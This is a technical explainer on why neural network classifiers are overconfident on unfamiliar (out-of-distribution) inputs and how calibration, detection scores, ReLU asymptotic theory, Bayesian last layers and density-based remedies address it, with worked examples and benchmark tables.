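# Contrastive training and adversarial training as partial remedies for overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

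## What overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs is and how it is measured

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal, news stories into subjects, or scans into healthy and diseased. Neural networks learn to do this from labelled examples, and for each new input they output a probability for every class. A common fault of these networks is overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Given an input unlike anything in the training data, a network often assigns a probability close to 1 to one of its classes, although none of them is right. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different source than the training data. Overconfidence matters wherever people act on the probability. If a hospital passes only low-confidence scans to a doctor, no doctor will check an unfamiliar scan that the network misclassifies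 with high confidence.

### A cat-or-dog classifier and an airplane

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a simple case: a network that learned only to tell cats from dogs receives a picture of an airplane. The network processes the picture in stages. Its earlier layers turn the pixels into features, a vector of numbers that represents the image, which researchers usually take from the second-to-last layer. The last layer turns the features into logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

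$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network's confidence is the highest of these probabilities. The probabilities of the $K$ known classes always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these", so the confidence is always at least $1/K$. With only two classes, cat and dog, the network gives the airplane a probability of at least 0.5 for one of them.

It can easily get far more, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a clear photo of a cat produces logits of 6 for cat and 1 for dog. The difference is 5, and the confidence is 0.993. If the airplane produces −2 for cat and −7 for dog, the difference is again 5 and the confidence is again 0.993, even though two low scores could suggest that the picture shows neither animal. As Li and colleagues point out, the airplane only needs to have some feature that happens to separate cats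 from dogs.

This design assumes that no classes exist beyond those in the training data, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed-set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) blamed the softmax layer for much of the trouble because it makes this assumption. They also warned against simply rejecting inputs for which the network's confidence falls below a threshold. They found that this helps somewhat, but that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities for every class.

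Unfamiliar inputs are called near OOD if they resemble the training classes, as a fox resembles a dog, and far OOD if they plainly do not, like the airplane. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as familiar data. Its near group contains photographs of other objects, from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and its far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to separate near from far by meaning, so the benchmark instead uses how well existing detectors performed on each dataset. Far OOD images are therefore easier to detect on ImageNet partly by definition. Far images are expected to be easier to detect in general, but on CIFAR-100, the common method of thresholding the softmax confidence separates near OOD images from familiar ones slightly better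 than it separates far ones.

Researchers also choose where to draw the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro counts a dog breed missing from the training photos as OOD, whereas Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photo of a dog as familiar, since "dog" is still the right answer.

### Calibration on familiar data

Confidence is only useful if it matches how often the classifier is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration in this sense: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure the mismatch they use the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

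$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues found that a small network from the 1990s was well calibrated on CIFAR-100, while a 110-layer one was more accurate but much too confident. They attribute this partly to the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out familiar data. This changes the confidence but not the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

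A classifier can be well calibrated on familiar data and still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a classifier is given 1,000 photos of cats and dogs. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 800 of them and gets 760 right (95%), and it assigns 0.70 to the other 200 and gets 140 right (70%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Now suppose it is also given 100 photos of airplanes and gets them all wrong, each with a confidence of 0.95. The ECE on the airplanes alone is 0.95, but the ECE on all 1,100 photos is only about 0.09 because the familiar photos dilute the error. A modest overall ECE can therefore hide a total failure on a small group.

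Real networks show the same weakness under milder changes. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment by Ovadia and colleagues (2019), who corrupted test images with increasing severity. Calibration error grew with severity for every method they tried, whereas an ideal classifier's confidence would have fallen along with its accuracy. The error grew least for ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks.

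### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gave an early and rather extreme demonstration of this overconfidence. It used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly mutated images at random and kept a mutant if the network gave some class a higher probability than it had for any earlier image. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced images that look like static but that a handwritten-digit classifier labeled as a particular digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

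Classifiers trained on ImageNet were harder to fool. When the algorithm mutated single pixels, the median confidence reached only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although confidence still exceeded 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. When it evolved regular patterns instead, the median rose to 88%, about the level for natural photographs. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that this happens because a classifier only divides up the space of possible images, so the region it assigns to "starfish" may be vastly larger than the region that real starfish photos occupy. The classifier can therefore be almost certain that a synthetic image is a starfish when the image lies deep inside the assigned region but far from any real starfish photo.

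They also tried adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra class and retraining. This did not help the digit classifier. Even after 15 rounds, evolution kept finding new images that it classified with 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, the median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspected that the artificial patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. Fooling images come from a deliberate search, so they show how bad the worst case can be. Typical OOD data is needed to measure how a classifier treats an ordinary picture of, say, an airplane.

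### Scores that flag unfamiliar inputs

A detector alongside the classifier computes one number, the detection score, from the logits or the features and compares it with a threshold. Open-set recognition and novelty detection are closely related tasks from neighbouring fields. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these tasks differ more in test protocol than in method.

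The simplest score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the model's confidence, measured as its maximum softmax probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score as a baseline. It works to the extent that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower confidence than familiar ones, even when their confidence is high. Li and colleagues stress that the score doesn't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. For example, a blurry photo that could be a cat or a dog gets low confidence even though it is familiar.

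Other scores use the logits directly, which keeps the overall level that softmax discards. One is the energy score, $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, reports that familiar inputs often have lower energy. In the example above, the cat has an energy of about −6 and the airplane about +2, although their confidences are identical.

A third approach measures distance in feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score of an input with features $f(x)$ is its negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

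$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matters because features vary more in some directions than in others. If the training data have variance 4 along one feature and 0.25 along another, with no correlation between them, a step of length 2 from the class mean gives a squared distance of 1 in the first direction and 16 in the second.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption on real features and found that it failed. Their own score, which drops the assumption, scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from an input to its $k$-th closest training example (the 50th, for CIFAR-10). A greater distance indicates a less familiar input. The threshold is set using only familiar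 data, usually so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

### Measuring stated confidence and detection

The usual measure of stated confidence is the mean maximum confidence, which is the average confidence over a dataset. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports it for each test set. On OOD data it should be close to $1/K$ for $K$ classes, or 0.5 for a classifier of cats and dogs.

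Detection has two common measures, and an invented example can illustrate both. In it, five familiar photos receive confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and five OOD pictures receive 0.96, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55.

AUROC is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD input. Five familiar inputs and five OOD inputs make 25 pairs. The two highest familiar scores are each above all five OOD scores, the next two are each above four, and the 0.70 is above two. The familiar input therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

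FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. With only five familiar photos, all five must be accepted, since four would be 80%. This puts the threshold at 0.70, which also accepts three of the five OOD pictures, so the FPR@95 is 60%. This measure depends heavily on the least typical familiar inputs. If the lowest-scoring familiar photo had scored 0.88 instead of 0.70, the AUROC would have risen only from 0.80 to 0.88, while the FPR@95 would have dropped from 60% to 20%.

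Published figures need some care because papers define their measures differently. Sun and colleagues use FPR@95 as defined above, while Lee and colleagues report its complement, the share of OOD inputs caught. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their figure is the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC does not reflect how rare OOD inputs are. In a stream of 10,000 inputs that includes ten OOD ones, a threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs raises about 500 false alarms to catch ten OOD inputs at most. A detector with a high AUROC can also make bad errors on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, showed it pictures of clothing and got an AUROC of 0.97 from the spread of its probabilities, but the network assigned almost no uncertainty to some of the garments.

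Which score is best depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues compared them on networks with standard training and obtained these AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

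On near OOD images for ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score is barely better than chance, and plain confidence works better than both distances. Results also depend heavily on the choice of OOD set. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 9% of house numbers and 84% of scenery photographs as familiar, with the same network and familiar data.

### Lower confidence and better detection

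A network can become less confident on OOD inputs without those inputs becoming easier to detect, and the reverse can also happen. If a change to the network moved each of the ten scores in the earlier example halfway towards 0.5, the mean maximum confidence on the OOD pictures would fall from 0.74 to 0.62. The order of the scores would not change, so the AUROC would still be 0.80 and the FPR@95 still 60%. Temperature scaling also preserves the order of the scores when there are two classes, and nearly preserves it when there are more. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it moved the near-OOD AUROC of the softmax score from 0.880 to 0.881 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.760 to 0.771 on ImageNet.

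The reverse also happens. Sun and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 network and changed only the score. The average FPR@95 over five OOD datasets was 58% with softmax confidence and 29% with nearest-neighbour distance. The network's probabilities were the same in both cases, so they were just as misleading as before.

A classifier can be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than another and still have a higher AUROC, even when both quantities are computed from the same score. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had a mean confidence of 83% on images of uniform noise, which contain no digits, but real digits almost always scored higher, so the AUROC was 0.99. Their newsgroup classifier had a mean confidence of only 65% on posts about topics missing from its training data, but its AUROC was 0.75.

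Two changes to training are meant to reduce these problems. A contrastive loss pulls the features of matching inputs together and pushes those of other inputs apart. Adversarial training searches for the worst small change to an input and trains the network on the result, using either the correct label or, when the search starts from noise, a penalty on high confidence. The penalty acts directly on the stated confidence. Hein and colleagues had a particular reason to want it, having proved that in a common type of network the confidence tends to 1 as almost any input is scaled up without limit. A contrastive loss acts on the features, so it may improve a distance score without making the softmax output any less confident.

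## Theory: why confidence grows far from the training data

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to networks whose hidden units use the ReLU function, $\max(0,t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It also allows convolutions, skip connections and pooling, so it covers most standard image classifiers. The theorem identifies a source of overconfidence in the architecture itself, one that training can weaken but is unlikely to remove.

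### The theorem and its proof

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Within one region, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

$$z_k(x) = v_k^\top x + a_k$$

The vector $v_k$ holds the slopes of the logit of class $k$. Suppose that in no region do two classes have the same slope vector. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ whose probability tends to 1 as a factor $\alpha$ scales the input up:

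$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof divides the input space into regions according to which hidden units are on, passing their value along, and which are off, giving zero. Within a region, every layer only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so the logits are linear in the input. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ on/off patterns, so there are finitely many regions. Each region is an intersection of half-spaces and is therefore convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

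The ray $\alpha x$, followed outwards from the origin, passes through each region at most once. If it left a region and later came back, the stretch in between would join two points of that region while lying outside it, which is impossible because the region is convex. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

In that last region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha m_k + a_k$, where $m_k = v_k^\top x$ is its slope along the ray. Two different slope vectors give the same $m_k$ only for inputs on a particular hyperplane, which has no volume, and this is why the theorem says "almost every". For all other inputs a single class $k^*$ has the largest slope. Its probability is

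$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-\alpha (m_{k^*} - m_l) + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

and every term of the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows.

If the logits of two classes differ by $0.2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the scaling factor, the confidence is 0.55 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$. Confidence also grows if both logits fall, one slightly more slowly than the other.

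The condition on the slope vectors is weak. If two classes shared the largest slope, they would split the probability in a fixed ratio and the confidence would stay below 1. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine normal training producing this, unless the network's output is constant, and knew of no way to enforce it. However, the theorem gives no general distance at which confidence becomes high, and confidence can fall before the ray reaches its last region.

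*Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains the same geometry intuitively. Training data leads a network to place region boundaries where the data lies. Nothing leads it to place more boundaries beyond the data, so the outermost pieces continue into space that the data never constrained.

### Why changing the temperature cannot help

Temperature scaling divides the slopes of all logits in the last region by the same number $T$. The largest slope remains the largest, so the gap still grows without bound. With $T = 2$, the confidence in the example reaches 0.99995 at a factor of 100 instead of 50.

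### Images, dates and other inputs

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. A photograph whose brightest value is 0.5 reaches the limit at a factor of 2, where the confidence in the example has risen only from 0.55 to 0.60. Hein and colleagues therefore note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. It does not explain why a cat-or-dog classifier might be confident about a photo of an airplane, which has ordinary pixel values.

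Scaling up an input can still produce high confidence on valid images. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a normally trained classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. When they clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range, over 98% of them on every dataset still received more than 95% confidence. But the clipped images are unusual. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in uniform noise end up at the maximum, so the image is mostly white.

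Many other inputs, such as dates, have no upper limit, and often only some of a network's inputs grow. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extended the theorem to this case. Their classifiers predict the stage of the disease from the features of a brain scan and its date. The scan features stay fixed while the date grows, so they only add a constant to each unit in the first layer. Including this constant in the unit's bias gives a ReLU network of the date alone, to which the original theorem applies.

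The condition then has to hold for this smaller network, which is a slightly stronger requirement than the one Hoffmann and Klein state. If the logits in the last region depend on the scan but not on the date, the confidence will not change as the date grows, even though the full slope vectors can all differ.

### Networks whose logits fade with distance

Not every classifier behaves in this way. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the $N$ training inputs $x_l$:

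$$z_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from all training inputs every bump is close to zero. All logits are then close to zero too, and softmax turns equal logits into equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues made this precise in a second theorem. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input, and let $A$ be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. Every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if

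$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}$$

The proof bounds the difference between any two logits by $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. The condition makes this at most $\log(1+K\epsilon)$, which keeps every probability within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$. For ten classes with $\gamma = 1$, $A = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the required distance is about 2.2, and beyond it every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11.

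A classifier can therefore have low confidence far from its training data, and the theorem gives the distance at which this happens. Hein and colleagues called achieving something similar with neural networks a very important open problem.

### Both kinds of training leave the theorem in force

Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its architecture. The network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies whether the training used correct labels or penalised confidence near noise. Training can at most increase the scaling factor needed to produce high confidence. If it cut the gap in the example from $0.2\alpha$ to $0.02\alpha$, confidence would still reach 0.99995 at a factor of 500. Hein and colleagues found that low-confidence adversarial training raised the required factor on three of four datasets but did not prevent high confidence.

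Contrastive training has the same problem if the classifier on top is linear. When a ReLU network learns its features with a contrastive loss and a linear layer turns them into logits, the combined network is still piecewise linear, because a linear function of a piecewise linear function is piecewise linear. It therefore meets the conditions of the theorem, however good the features are.

In the last region, the features have the form $\alpha u + c$ for fixed vectors $u$ and $c$, so their squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean grows like $\alpha^2$ unless $u$ is zero. The distance score therefore flags a sufficiently distant input even as the softmax confidence tends to 1. The energy score is less reliable. It rises, as it should, if all the logit slopes are negative, but it falls without limit if the largest slope is positive, making the input look more and more familiar.

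### Normalised features and cosine logits

Contrastive methods often scale each feature vector to length 1. A classifier can do the same and use as its logits the cosines between the features $\phi(x)$ and one weight vector $w_k$ per class, divided by a temperature $\tau$:

$$z_k(x) = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{w_k^\top \phi(x)}{\lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert \phi(x) \rVert}$$

This breaks the argument for unlimited confidence, because the division by $\lVert \phi(x) \rVert$ makes the logits nonlinear and keeps them between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$. What happens along a ray follows from the form $\alpha u + c$. As $\alpha$ grows, the constant $c$ matters less and less, and the direction of the features tends to the direction of $u$. Each logit therefore tends to a fixed number, namely the cosine between $w_k$ and $u$, divided by $\tau$. (If $u$ is zero, the features equal $c$ from some point on,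 and the logits are constant as well.)

The confidence thus tends to a constant below 1, but this constant need not be anywhere near $1/K$. It is uniform only if $u$ has the same cosine with every class vector. Suppose that there are ten classes and that $u$ points exactly along one class vector and at right angles to the others. The limit is then

$$\frac{e^{1/\tau}}{e^{1/\tau} + 9}$$

The confidence is 0.45 at $\tau = 0.5$ and above 0.9999 at $\tau = 0.07$. In practice, the classifier with $\tau = 0.07$ is as overconfident as one with linear logits.

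Temperature matters here, unlike before, because the logits are bounded. Raising it can bring the limit arbitrarily close to uniform. But a familiar input whose features point along its class vector has the same cosines as the distant input does in the limit, and so the same confidence of 0.45 at $\tau = 0.5$. Normalisation has discarded the length of the feature vector, which could have distinguished the two inputs. The nearest-neighbour score from the previous section also uses features of length 1, so its distance tends to a constant too and can never exceed 2.

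### Bayesian last layers

To get lower confidence far away, one can change the model so that its uncertainty grows with distance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed a cheap way to do this. Ordinary training yields a single set of weights. A Bayesian last layer has a Gaussian distribution over its weights instead, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and averages the predictions over it. For two classes and features $\phi$, the confidence is approximately $\sigma(|z|)$ with

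$$z = \frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts a logit gap into a probability. The numerator is the average gap, and $\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$ is the variance of the gap.

Along a ray the features grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and so does the average gap. The variance grows like $\alpha^2$, and its square root again like $\alpha$. The growth cancels, and $z$ settles at a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the confidence in the limit is at most

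$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, that is, the variance of the weights in the direction where it is least. The bound is always below 1, although it can be too loose to be useful. For $\lVert \mu \rVert = 1$ it is 0.83 if the smallest eigenvalue is 1, and 0.9999999 if it is 0.01.

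Kristiadi and colleagues obtained the Gaussian with a Laplace approximation, which centres the distribution on the trained weights and derives its covariance from the curvature of the training objective there. This needs no retraining, and with two classes it leaves the predicted class unchanged. The only remaining choice is the variance assigned to the weights before any data comes in. A larger variance lowers confidence far from the training data, but also on familiar inputs. The researchers tuned it to give high confidence on familiar images and low confidence on noise.

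With the two CIFAR-10 classes that are hardest to tell apart, the ordinary network had a mean confidence of 98.9% on noise images scaled up by a factor of 100. Temperature scaling lowered this only to 97.6%, whereas the Bayesian last layer lowered it to 50.6%, almost the ideal 50%. However, the Bayesian last layer also lowered mean confidence on familiar images from 96.3% to 76.4%.

The proof covers only two classes. For ten, Kristiadi and colleagues relied on experiments, this time with noise scaled by 2,000:

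| Familiar data | OOD data | Mean confidence, ordinary | Mean confidence, Bayesian | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 63% | 46% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 75% | 57% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 99% | 17% | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digits | Scaled noise | 100% | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The last row shows a clear failure, which a Gaussian over the weights of all layers partly repaired, giving 56% confidence. On real photographs, the Bayesian layer made the classifier clearly less confident but hardly improved detection, because confidence on familiar images fell too.

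Hoffmann and Klein tried the same remedy on their brain scans. They trained on data from 2005 to 2008 and tested on scans of some of the same participants from 2016 to 2022. A network that used only the current scan and its date had a calibration error of 0.10 within the training period and 0.52 on the later scans. Adding a Bayesian last layer reduced the error on the later scans to 0.38. Giving the network each patient's earlier scans and scores instead reduced it to 0.22, and doing both reduced it to 0.18. The later test set held only 92 scans from 42 people. The first network's F1 score also fell from 49% to 6% on the later scans, so part of its calibration error comes from lost accuracy and would have appeared even if its confidence had not grown.

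### Making the limit uniform

The confidence levels off because the variance grows only like $\alpha^2$, so a variance that grows faster should push the confidence down to the uniform value. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) added to the logits a Gaussian process, a random function, with mean zero. It corresponds to infinitely many extra ReLU units spread over the whole input space, and its variance grows like $\alpha^3$. In the two-class formula, $z$ then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, and the confidence tends to 0.5. Under their approximations, they proved that the confidence tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$.

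The earlier example makes the difference visible. The average gap is again $0.2\alpha$, and the variance of the gap is an invented $0.04\alpha^2$ for the Bayesian layer and $0.04\alpha^3$ for the extension:

| Model | Confidence at factor 1 | At 10 | At 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| With cubic variance | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

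The added variance is negligible near the training data. This protects predictions on familiar inputs, but the basic version therefore barely affects unfamiliar inputs that lie close by. To address this, Kristiadi and colleagues added the same kind of variance to the network's hidden layers, where an input can be far from the training data even if its pixels are not. On CIFAR-10, the FPR@95 averaged over five OOD sets was 39% for the ordinary network, 30% with a Bayesian last layer and 24% with the extension. On CIFAR-100 it was 72%, 70% and 63%, so most OOD images were still accepted as familiar. These results were obtained after tuning on noise images, which slightly worsened calibration on familiar data. A single number per layer sets the variance for both outliers and nearby training data.

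### Models of where the data lies

Another group of remedies estimates how likely it is that an input is familiar at all. Call this probability $s(x)$. The classifier then mixes the network's own probabilities with uniform ones:

$$p(y \mid x) = s(x)\, p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - s(x)\bigr) \frac{1}{K}$$

The predicted class stays the same. Even if the network is completely certain, the confidence is at most $s(x) + (1-s(x))/K$, so the predicted distribution approaches uniform wherever $s(x)$ tends to zero.

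In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) compute $s(x)$ from two Gaussian mixture models, one fitted to the familiar data and the other to a large collection of varied images. If $b(x)$ is the first density divided by the second, and both sources are equally likely beforehand, then $s = b/(1+b)$. The guarantee requires every Gaussian in the second mixture to be wider than every Gaussian in the first. The first density then falls faster than the second far from the training data, so $b(x)$ tends to zero. Meinke and Hein proved that the confidence tends to $1/K$ and, for any chosen margin, gave an explicit distance beyond which the confidence is within that margin of $1/K$.

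In a ten-dimensional example, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2, respectively. A typical familiar input lies about 3 from the centre. If there are ten classes and the network itself is always certain of its prediction, the overall confidence is 0.97 at a distance of 3, 0.17 at 5 and 0.10 at 6.

Photographs are much harder to describe with Gaussians. Meinke and Hein chose Gaussians because their densities are easy to control far from the data, whereas other researchers had found that stronger generative models can assign high density to unfamiliar images. The poor fit matters close to the data. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, their model had an AUROC of 0.942, against 0.873 for an ordinary network. But outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure on the same collection of varied images,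 reached 0.953 without a density model. The improvement on near OOD images therefore seems to come from the extra training images, while the density model adds the guarantee far from the data.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, replace the two densities with a second, small ReLU network trained to tell familiar images from OOD ones. Its output $g(x)$ gives $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$. They force all weights in its last layer to be negative. The ReLU units feeding that layer never go below zero, and along a ray at least one of them grows without limit, except in a case that they never met in their checks. The negative weights turn this growth into a fall in $g(x)$ to minus infinity, so $s(x)$ goes to zero. The classifier's confidence therefore becomes uniform, whereas the same linear growth makes an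 ordinary network certain. The method loses almost no accuracy.

The guarantee does little for images that resemble the training classes. With CIFAR-100 as familiar data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, Meinke and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.766, slightly below the 0.777 of an ordinary network. Outlier exposure with the same training outliers did about as poorly, at 0.774. How such a classifier treats near OOD images depends on its training outliers and on what its features retain. The guarantee constrains neither, because it applies only in the limit of large $\alpha$.

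## Theory: why features learned from labels can miss what is strange

Training on labels does little to make a network retain information that doesn't help separate the classes. Garrepalli (2022) argues in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* that identifying one of $K$ classes takes only about $\log_2 K$ bits. For ten classes that is fewer than four bits, so one would expect a classifier to discard most of the other information in an image.

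Li and colleagues build a general objection on this. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but a distance score measures how unusual the input's features are, and a logit score measures how uncertain the network's label prediction is. These quantities are often correlated, but Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the scores will make them measure the same thing.

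### Indistinguishable features

Li and colleagues trained a network to classify three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network can tell cats from the vehicles using any feature that cats have and vehicles lack, and dogs have most of those features too.

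To measure the same problem in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and OOD images and is then tested on new images from the same two sources. They used features from two convolutional networks and two vision transformers (ViTs), all trained on ImageNet. On the harder OOD sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate inputs that a linear one cannot. Still, a detector that has seen only familiar data is unlikely to beat one that was also trained on examples of what it has to detect.

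Garrepalli had earlier used a nonlinear oracle, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. The network learned six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, and the remaining classes served as OOD data. In a further test, the network itself was trained on all the classes, which shows how much its features could have captured. These are the AUROCs for networks with the usual softmax training:

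| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest logit, the best ordinary score | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle on the same features | 0.905 | 0.803 |
| Oracle, network trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.822 |

The features contained much more information about novelty than the ordinary scores extracted from them. On both datasets, the gap between the ordinary score and the oracle is larger than the gap between ordinary features and features trained on every class. The CIFAR-100 figures warrant some caution because the networks classified only about 56% of the familiar images correctly.

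### Irrelevant features

A distance score can fail even when the features separate OOD inputs from familiar ones. Features vary along most directions for reasons unrelated to novelty, and a score that doesn't weight directions by their relevance adds up the variation along all of them.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is one familiar class and that its features, once rescaled by their covariance, follow a Gaussian with variance 1 in each of $d$ directions. OOD inputs follow the same Gaussian, except that its mean has moved by a vector of squared length $\Delta$. The squared Mahalanobis distance then has mean $d$ and variance $2d$ for familiar inputs, and mean $d + \Delta$ and variance $2d + 4\Delta$ for OOD inputs. If $d$ is large, both distances are roughly normal, which gives

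$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sqrt{d + \Delta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take a shift of length 3, so that $\Delta = 9$. The AUROC is about 0.67 with 100 directions and 0.58 with 512. If the score used only the direction of the shift, its AUROC would be 0.97. A linear oracle, which also learns which way the mean has moved, would reach 0.98 however many directions there are.

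Li and colleagues found this effect in their ImageNet networks. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to familiar and OOD features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC for the Mahalanobis score. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. For the ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear oracle.

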